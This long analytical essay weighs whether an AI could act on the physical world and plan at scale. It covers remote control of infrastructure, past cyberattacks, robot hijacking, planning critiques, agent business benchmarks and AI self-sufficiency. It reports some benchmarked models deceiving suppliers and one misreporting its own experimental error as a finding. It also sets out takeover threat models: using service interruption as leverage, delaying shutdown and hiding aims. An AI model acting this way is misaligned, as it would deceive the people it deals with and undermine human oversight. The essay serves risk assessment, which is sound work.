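Computers already run power stations, waterworks, lifts and cranes, so an AI with access to them would have some ability to act on the physical world without solving any of the problems of robotics. A pump starts whenever its controller sends the right signal, whereas a worker may refuse an order or report it to the police. How much the AI could do would depend on what each machine can do under remote control.

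### Four grades of control

The lowest grade of control is reading a sensor, such as a tank's water-level gauge. This moves nothing, but it helps with the other grades. The second is switching something off, as an electricity company does when it disconnects a home through a smart meter. The third is steering an existing process, such as by raising the pressure in a pipeline. A process can only do what its builders designed it to do, so a person who controls every valve in a water works can deliver water, withhold it, spoil it or cause a flood, but cannot make a spare valve.

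The highest grade is general handling of objects, which includes fitting parts, clearing jams and repairing things that nobody has prepared for a machine. Moravec's paradox mainly concerns this grade. The table shows roughly how far remote control goes in different parts of the built world.

| Machinery | What operators can commonly do remotely | What still takes people on site |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Steer: open and close breakers, adjust generators | Replacing transformers, repairing lines |
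| Water works | Steer: run pumps, valves and chemical dosing | Mending burst pipes, cleaning filters |
| Pipelines | Steer: set pumps and valves | Finding and repairing leaks |
| Factories | Steer, mostly from a control room on site | Setting up for a new product, maintenance |
| Ports | Steer cranes at the most automated terminals | Securing containers on ships, repairs |
| Warehouses | Steer wheeled robots, with some handling | Picking awkward items, clearing jams |
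| Cars and lorries | Read data and unlock doors; steer only in driverless fleets | Loading, cleaning, repairs |
| Drones | Steer, and often drop a load | Loading, changing batteries, repairs |
| Buildings | Steer heating, lighting and door locks | Cleaning, plumbing, rewiring |

AI systems already control some of this machinery with the owner's permission. In 2018 Google let an AI directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the local control system checked against safety limits before applying them. The AI cut the energy used for cooling by about 30% on average, but it relied on pumps and fans that people had installed and still had to maintain.

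### Counting the machines

No organisation counts all the machinery that a computer can move, so the best available figures cover separate and partly overlapping groups.

The International Federation of Robotics estimates, using data from nearly all suppliers, that there were 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them that year, 59% of those in China. The estimate does not show how many robots have a network connection. Most repeat a fixed program with a tool made for one job. Someone who took over a welding robot would control a welding torch on a machine bolted to the floor, usually inside a cage.

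Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical processes such as power grids and waterworks. Security companies scan the internet for those that respond. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 in early 2026, up 4% from 2024, with nearly a third in the United States. Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) reports around 180,000 a month for 2025. The two companies search for different types of equipment, and Umbelino counts internet addresses instead of devices. These addresses often change, so one device can be counted more than once in a month.

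Consumer equipment is far more numerous. The market-research firm Juniper Research estimated that 192 million vehicles had a data connection in 2023, and forecast 367 million by 2027. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 119 million smart electricity meters in 2022, 72% of the country's electricity meters. Many of them let the utility cut off a customer's power remotely.

Solar panels need inverters to convert their current into the kind the grid uses, and manufacturers can often adjust the inverters over the internet. A 2025 study for the trade association SolarPower Europe found that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled well over 3 gigawatts of inverters in Europe. The continental grid keeps reserves to cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts, so a mistake or an intruder at one of these companies could affect much more than its own customers.

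### Connected does not mean controllable

Many connected devices only report readings, and others are decoys, called honeypots. Security researchers set these up to imitate industrial equipment so they can attract and study attackers. *Rouxii* (2026), a study of honeypots, cites a census of about 150,000 apparent control systems in which roughly one in five was a decoy or otherwise abnormal. Scanning companies try to filter out decoys, but the filters are unlikely to be perfect, according to *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025).

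An intruder may also not know whether a controller runs a city's main pump or a garden fountain. About 70% of the systems that Censys found were on consumer and mobile networks, where public records often list the phone company instead of the owner. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell what a device does, and also hard to warn its owner.

Even a machine with a good connection may keep its critical controls separate from it. A car can download maps through a system that cannot control the brakes. That separation sometimes fails. In 2015, two security researchers remotely cut the power of a Jeep on a motorway while a journalist was driving it. No one was hurt, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

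For other machines, internet scans understate how much someone could control. A scan will not find a car or solar inverter that contacts only its manufacturer, but the manufacturer may be able to remotely change every one it has sold. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and changed their driver-assistance software remotely. In November 2024 a Chinese manufacturer remotely disabled some solar inverters in the United States because of a commercial dispute. An AI that a manufacturer trusted with its updates would reach many more machines than one that had to break into them individually.

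### What attackers have moved, and for how long

Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of software causing physical damage. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

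On 23 December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged control equipment, so the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months. A year later, another attack on a substation near Kyiv cut about a fifth of the city's power for just over an hour.

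More recent attacks have also disrupted more than they have destroyed. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 extra litres of water a second for four hours, but this did no damage. On 29 December 2025 attackers cut remote communications with more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the country's computer emergency team, but the farms kept generating electricity. A wind turbine can run on its own controller for some time without a connection to the grid company.

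In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (ABC News, *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, counted more than 100 targets nationwide that month (eSecurity Planet, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*, 2026). In one of the more serious cases, in the city of Braham, attackers disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and the treatment plant (Cheek, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, 2026).

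CISA reported that some utilities told residents to boil their water and some had to work by hand for long periods. Elsewhere the attacks caused flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the harm depended partly on whether a controller operated equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, and that investigators did not publicly name the attackers.

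These attacks show that outsiders can reach real pumps and valves. But the United States has about 150,000 public water systems, so a hundred targets are less than 0.1% of them. The attackers probably found the worst-protected systems, and better-protected ones might have kept them out. Nobody knows, though, how much more damage the attackers would have done if they had wanted to cause as much harm as possible.

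### A day when the planes worked and the network did not

Accidents can show how much physical activity depends on software. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for four hours and 45 minutes. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data from one site in Texas and one in Arkansas had destabilised old air traffic control equipment and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres for aircraft en route.

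Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, some for other reasons, even though the aircraft, pilots and runways were all fine. The nationwide ground stop was the longest in 25 years. The backup arrangements worked well. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely because enough radar and radio still worked for controllers to track the planes and talk to pilots.

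Several other large organisations had outages in the same week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. No evidence tied the outages to one another or to an attack, and none showed that an AI system had caused them. (Someone did attack an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.)

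AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that installing them had caused the outage because some systems did not restart properly. A harmless use of AI can therefore cause interruptions if people have to change old systems in a hurry.

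### Robots that are one update away

Robots that can drive, fly or handle objects would give an intruder more options than pumps and breakers do. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of widely sold robots could be "a software update away" from control by a hostile state or an AI. These robots include driverless cars, drones, and household and business robots. In the paper's worst case, an adversary exploits a weakness that many robots share and directs them all at once. One example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach that disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity.

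For now, computer-controlled vehicles and aircraft are more worrying than humanoid robots, which are still few and clumsy. A car can block a road without any dexterity.

Vermeer and colleagues also think that existing good practice for machines under computer control could reduce the risk, if companies apply it properly. Their suggestions include:

- allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station
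- limiting a robot's speed and strength to what its job requires
- giving authorised people a secure channel for taking over or shutting down a robot
- preferring specialised robots, since a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) are less reassured, and argue in *Embodied AI* that current policies on industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover all the dangers. The two papers are compatible, because engineers may know how to secure a robot even if no law makes them do it. There is also a commercial reason to leave robots less secure. Isola's plan for language models to control robots over the internet could make robots useful much sooner, but it depends on the kind of open connection that Vermeer and colleagues suggest restricting. They accept that most restrictions on what robots can do would have an economic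 cost.

### Why stopping is easier than building

Remote control gives far more power to interrupt than to build or repair. An intruder may need to disable only one essential part of a factory to stop it, as Jones's argument about weak links implies. In a plant with 50 essential pumps, for example, shutting down one may halt production. But if a pump needs a new bearing, someone has to bring and fit one before production can restart, even if the intruder controls all 50 pumps.

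Repair also takes longer than the attack. The breakers in Ukraine opened almost at once, but crews needed hours to reach the substations and close them. If an attack destroyed large equipment, recovery could take years. The research firm Wood Mackenzie reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting an average of 128 weeks for a new power transformer. An AI could speed up some of the paperwork and design, but a factory would still have to wind the copper and a lorry would have to deliver the transformer.

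Past interruptions were short mainly because people could operate the equipment manually, which depends on having enough trained staff. Suppose a power company has 20 crews that can each restore three substations a day. They could restore 30 substations in half a day, but 3,000 would take 50 days. No recorded cyberattack has come close to that size. An attack that large is more plausible with AI, which could work on many targets at once. Umbelino also points out that installers often set up many sites in the same way, so a weakness at one is likely to exist at others. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

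Automation could also make equipment harder to run by hand over time, as companies employ fewer people who know how. Vermeer and colleagues similarly worry that after an attack through hijacked robots, the skilled people needed for repairs might be scarce because robots had taken over much of their work.

Local safety devices also limit the damage. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and no message sent over a network can keep it shut. Devices that run on software are less dependable. In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, although the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Attacks on fuel-tank gauges at petrol stations have disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, according to CPO Magazine.

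But safety devices usually work by stopping the process. An attack that might have caused an explosion instead stops production for a day, which protects people but still lets the attacker disrupt the plant. People often stop operations as a precaution too, as the FAA did when it grounded aircraft.

Keeping a control network separate from the internet also helps, but not always. Stuxnet got into Natanz even though Natanz was isolated. Some owners wrongly believe their equipment is isolated. CISA has warned that a contractor may have installed a mobile modem that isn't in any records, so the owner never checks it. Such mistakes can persist because the equipment can stay in service for 20 or 30 years.

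### Can interruption buy obedience?

An AI that could interrupt essential services might threaten to do so unless people built or repaired things for it. Criminals have shown that such threats can raise money. In May 2021 a gang locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and restarted the pipeline after five days. US authorities later recovered about half the money.

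A company that pays a ransom makes one small payment and gets its business back soon after. An AI that used threats to get a factory built would need its victims to cooperate for years. It would have to keep its access all that time while they searched for it, and each demonstration of its power would give them new clues. The victims would also need some reason to believe that the attacks would end if they obeyed.

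Governments have resisted far worse attacks. Russia followed its cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid with years of missile and drone strikes that destroyed much of the country's generating capacity, and Ukraine did not surrender. An AI would also have to avoid targets that would cut off its own electricity, which Lee pointed out it depends on.

Interruption may work better for delaying opponents, because a delay does not require their agreement. An AI could disrupt communications or transport while people were trying to shut it down. The value of a few hours' delay would depend on what the AI could do in that time, and it could not build much.

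An AI could also gain bargaining power without attacking or threatening anyone. If a utility let an AI run its pumps for ten years and no longer employed anyone who could run them by hand, the utility would find it very hard to switch the AI off. It could avoid this by continuing to train staff and practise manual operation.

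## Does the case against central planning apply to strategy at scale?

An AI that could run pumps over a network and pay people to do the rest would still have to decide what they should all do. Brooks and his allies criticised robots that plan first and act afterwards. An AI directing a large firm, a political campaign or a fleet of machines might fail in the same way as STRIPS, the planner whose plans stopped working when somebody moved a block. Their criticism contains three claims that could apply to any planner:

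- **Staleness:** the planner works from a model of the world, and the world keeps changing after the model is made.
- **Speed:** events move faster than the planner can think.
- **Local knowledge:** much of what the planner needs to know is known only to people on the spot.

Staleness and speed are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. Suppose that changes big enough to spoil a plan happen at random, once every m days on average. If the planner's information is a days old and it takes d days to decide, the chance that the plan still fits the facts is

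e^(−(a + d)/m)

If a company's market shifts every ten days on average, its sales reports are five days old, and its managers take five days to decide, its plans fit the facts about 37% of the time. An AI that decided instantly would raise this to 61%, but extra intelligence would not raise it further. Using reports only a day old would then raise it to 90%.

### Tin, spruce and motorcycles

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) points out that nobody ever has all the knowledge an economy runs on. Besides scientific knowledge, this includes "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. A central planner would receive this local knowledge as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices avoid this problem. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds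 a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of users economise on tin without having to know why.

Hayek objected to a single plan for a whole economy. He regarded competition as planning by many separate people, and preferred it. An AI running one company would be one of those separate planners, and it could use market prices like any other. His argument would apply in full only to an AI that replaced the market, as a single system in charge of a fully automated economy might.

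The political scientist James C. Scott studied planners who changed the world to match their records. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described German foresters who cleared mixed woodland and planted even rows of Norway spruce, because such a forest is easy to count and manage. The first crop grew well on soil that the old forest had enriched. The second did worse, with losses of 20–30% in some places, and the damage took about a century to become obvious. Faster calculation would not have helped the foresters, because their records covered timber but not soil.

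Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill that such schemes ignore. He thought formal organisations rely heavily on it, and his best evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees bring a workplace to a halt by doing exactly what the rules require. An AI that gave workers detailed instructions would have the same weakness if they stopped supplying what the instructions left out.

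Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, doubted that planning produces most strategies. He called a strategy emergent if it is a pattern in an organisation's actions that nobody intended beforehand. One of his examples was Honda, which entered the American market in 1959 hoping to sell large motorcycles. These broke down because Americans rode them further and faster than the Japanese did. But people kept asking about the small 50cc bikes that Honda's staff used for errands in Los Angeles, and the company eventually built its American business on those. In *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994), Mintzberg argued that planners overrate their ability to predict, to think well at a distance from daily operations, and to produce new ideas by following a procedure.

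Armies have to plan despite all these objections. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, thought a commander could not count on any plan beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted orders to give the purpose and leave out whatever the subordinate could decide on the spot, an approach now known as mission command. It has its own drawbacks. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian general attacked what he took for a French rearguard, ran into an entire corps and upset Moltke's larger plan. Other commanders heard the guns and marched to help without orders. The Prussians won, but they lost more men than the French.

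### Does strategy reward intelligence?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* (2022), argue that even with good information, AI will have a smaller advantage over people in long-range strategy than in short tasks with a clear measure of success. An AI can practise a short task millions of times and learn from each result, but over longer periods the world becomes so unpredictable that extra thinking helps less and less. People can also use AI tools for the short tasks, so an AI with long-term aims of its own would be competing against people with much the same tools.

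Unpredictability can limit even a planner with far better information. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, a planner who starts with information 1,000 times as accurate can forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Human leaders provide some evidence too. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer compared the military enlistment tests of more than a million Swedish men with their later careers, and found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. That is well above average but far from exceptional, which suggests that running a company depends on much besides intelligence. However, the study covers only the human range of ability, so it provides little evidence about a system far outside that range.

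I would not lean on the argument about tools as heavily as on the one about prediction.

A person who always follows an AI's advice has handed the strategy over to the AI, no matter who signs the orders. Good strategy also does not always require long forecasts. Honda succeeded by noticing something that was already happening, and an AI that made thousands of good short-term decisions might do very well without predicting far ahead.

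### An AI can look again

Unlike STRIPS, current AI agents usually take a step, read the result and then choose the next step, so in this respect they are closer to Brooks's robots. Outdated information is much less of a problem for a planner that checks the facts every few minutes. But the agent is still limited to what its data show, like the photocopier in Suchman's study.

An AI can also run many copies of itself. Head offices work from summaries because nobody has time to read everything. If a company has 10,000 sites and each produces 20 pages of reports a day, reading them all would take 1,000 people, each reading 200 pages a day. Copies of an AI could read every page, make decisions at each site and pass on what they learned. This deals with the part of Hayek's problem that comes from summarising by moving decisions to the people or copies on the spot, which is largely what he recommended.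 The copies could share the same aims and training from the start, which is an advantage over Moltke's generals, but they would also tend to share the same blind spots.

Large organisations already combine central plans with local discretion. The economist Herbert Simon observed that much of the activity in a market economy takes place inside firms, where managers coordinate work through instructions rather than prices. So large-scale planning is possible, but it is harder to say whether AI agents are good at it.

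### Fridges and vending machines

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the restocking. The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, Claudius passed up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

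Claudius had fresh information and could think faster than any shopkeeper, so stale information and slow thinking don't explain its mistakes. It looked at the results of its actions but did not reliably change its behavior in response.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated weeks with a loss. One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them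 that a 1958 US law forbids it.

The shop also did badly when customers tried to exploit it, as a rival or an enemy would. Tangermann, writing in Futurism, describes a trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom where reporters tried to break the AI. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and soon went broke.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests the same skills in simulation. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, during which it has to find suppliers, negotiate, and cope with late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages as of September:

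| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | 18 |

All of these models can therefore keep a simple business going for a year. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best score (cited in Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*). Some of the models' profits also came from deceiving suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Real suppliers would eventually stop delivering or go to court.

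Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models, came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, even though it knew more about its situation than the other models did. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it realised it was being tested and recalled details from a paper about the test. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers, but it placed orders too small for the wholesale discount and bargained weakly.

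Andon Labs has since tested models in the real economy with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each devised and ran five online businesses with no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89, but made no sales. A business selling funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. This is weak evidence about what the models could do in a year, because few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either and the rules banned unsolicited messages to customers. It does show that real customers are much harder to find than simulated ones.

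### Work that is hard to score

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work fit Barak and Edelman's distinction between well-measured tasks and other tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models in October by the standards they apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

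One failure by GPT-6 Astra shows a planner trusting its own model of events. It ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities, even though it had the information it needed to recognize the mistake. A competent researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The models tended to stick with their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. That is a serious fault in a strategist, who has to know when a plan is going wrong. But if the two rounds are comparable,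 Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in one release.

Agents also need to learn over months of work. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, a complex strategy game. GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's October update. Finding the card was good strategy, but Epoch AI then banned it, and human opponents would also respond to a winning trick once they had seen it.

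### Ten thousand agents and one equation

The most impressive case of coordination among AI agents comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. The agents showed that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work was organised.

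OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other famous problems and gave them this result. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution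 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

This is strong evidence that thousands of copies can explore separately and share what they find. It also looks more like Mintzberg's account of strategy than a central plan, because an unexpected success led to the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. But people made that decision. They had also started the effort after hearing a rumour that two problems of this kind had been solved, and strategists rarely get such encouragement.

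The three objections to planning also don't apply to mathematics. The equations do not change while the agents work, so m in the formula is infinite and a plan never becomes outdated. Everything the agents need can be written down. Nobody is trying to mislead them, and they can use Lean to check definitively whether a proof is correct. By contrast, a company that launches a product may wait a year to learn whether it was a good idea, and even then won't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

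### A thousand targets in a day

War is close to the opposite case. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials, including one by Newsweek in November, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that the company did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

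Until the findings are public, outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed. If the press reports are right, the strike is a clear example of stale data, which speed made more dangerous. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is out of date in a way that would kill civilians. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would make such a mistake about every 20 days, while one that strikes 1,000 a day would make one about every day unless it also checked the records faster. Acting, looking at the result and revising can't solve this problem, because a strike can't be undone. The reported warnings also suggest that some people had doubts that never reached, or never persuaded, those who could have stopped the strike.

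### Where the objection still holds

The claim about speed applies least to strategy. An AI is too slow to catch a falling cup, but most decisions in a firm or a campaign take days, and an AI can make them in minutes. It still has to wait for the results. Signs of failing soil take decades to appear in a forest, however fast the planner thinks.

The objection that a central planner's information goes out of date also applies to strategy wherever observation is expensive or infrequent and mistakes are hard to undo. An AI running warehouses full of sensors can keep its model of them up to date, but one relying on old satellite pictures of a foreign town has to wait for new pictures or ask somebody who lives there, however clever it is.

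Of the arguments against central planning, the one about local knowledge applies most strongly to strategy at scale, but only for knowledge that nobody records or that somebody has a reason to hide. Copies of an AI can read every report a company writes, but a foreman who distrusts the project can leave out the important part. This is a smaller problem for an AI that works openly inside an institution, where staff usually want the work to succeed and will point out mistakes. An AI pursuing aims that people opposed would lose much of that help, and opponents would deliberately feed it false information. To avoid relying on people's reports, it would need its own sensors and machines in the places that mattered to its plans.

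## How many people do AI systems still depend on?

An AI that never hired anyone would still depend on people, because they run the power stations and chip factories it needs. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, proposed a way to judge when this dependence would end. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

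At first the AIs would only have to keep the power on and the buildings in repair. They could even grow in number for a while without new hardware, by making their software efficient enough to fit more copies on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power plants. Even if the AIs knew how to run a power plant, they would have too few robots in place when the people died if people had still been running all the plants. Cotra expects only a short delay between AIs becoming able to do such work and being used for it. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter where the post first appeared, she doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

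An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon stop working. A post by the research group AI Impacts describes this as suicide, because data centres need a working grid and their chips last only about five to seven years. The AI might hope to learn the missing skills afterwards, but its survival would depend on abilities it had never tried. If it practised first by running its own grid or chip factory, people could notice that more easily than they could notice hidden aims. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, since an AI with no interest in surviving would not be deterred.

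Power would fail much sooner than chips. Without operators and fuel, most grids would probably collapse within days. But if chips last six years on average and fail at a steady rate, about 19% of them would still work after ten years (e^(−10/6) ≈ 0.19). Some people therefore think an AI could survive by scavenging. A few robots with solar panels would collect chips from empty buildings, build more robots from spare parts, and take decades to develop a simpler way of making chips. Sceptics reply that each robot made from scrap would be worse than the one that built it. Today's robots often need a person to rescue them, which supports the sceptics. An AI that expected to have better robots in a few years would also have good reason to wait for them.

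### Minds or bodies

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated in Asterisk when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their software is not good enough, as was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from ready. He shares Brooks's doubts about robot hands, and adds that a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week will not pay for itself. Even after somebody builds a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair, partly because Starship's delivery robots have spread slowly.

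Lee also suspects that steel and plastic may never do some things that flesh can, such as heal a cut. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra replies that AI might skip humanoids and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, though he thinks it could take decades.

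Language models got better at controlling existing robot arms in 2026, which supports Cotra's argument about software. But this progress isn't evidence about how long the arms last or what they cost to repair, and Lee's case is strongest on those two points.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how good humanoid robots become and how many are made. Cotra would also track robot hands, and how much of the work of making and powering AI still needs people. Lee puts more weight on price and ease of repair. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands would be enough to change his mind, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced quickly and companies still made few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people were still essential. He expects specialised robots to do 95–99% of many jobs, while a person carries the parts and fixes breakdowns.

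The number of humanoid robots is rising fast. Denain and Rivière estimate that production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, and that at the same pace it would reach about 75 million in 2031. They consider this extrapolation very speculative, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Lee is waiting for growth in robots that do useful work, which these figures do not yet show.

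### From the mine to the data centre

Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) maps 109 stages and 394 sites in the supply chain behind AI. According to Globaia, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply at 32 of those stages. The table groups the chain into six parts.

| Part of the chain | What it provides | Typical work for people on site |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Quartz, copper, rare earths | Running and repairing heavy machines |
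| Materials plants | Pure silicon, wafers, special gases and chemicals | Maintenance, handling dangerous materials |
| Equipment makers | Machines that print and etch circuits | Assembly, alignment, installation |
| Chip plants | Finished chips | Maintenance, tracing faults |
| Data centres | Computing | Installing servers, replacing failed parts |
| Power systems | Electricity | Repairing lines, replacing transformers |

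Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world, but they still employ a lot of people. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists 83,825 employees at the Taiwanese company, which makes most of the leading AI chips. Of these, 24,404 (29%) were technicians and 40,477 were professionals, a group that includes engineers. An AI could take over some of the professionals' work without a robot, but many engineers also have to go into the plant when a machine malfunctions.

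Chipmakers are trying to automate the manual work that remains in their plants. Samsung has set up a robotics team for this, according to ETNews' *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reports that the team will probably start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Three rival chipmakers are also reportedly working on a shared standard for charging mobile robots, to prepare for plants with no staff, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*.

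Robots in chip plants now mostly do inspections. At GlobalFoundries' plant in Singapore, two four-legged Spot robots have patrolled the equipment floor below the production area since April 2026. They have made more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99%, according to inews24's *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* (2026). Elsewhere the company uses Spot to read gauges and look for overheating pumps, but a person still has to fix any hot pump the robot finds. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026) reports that the company will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid with hands, in early 2027.

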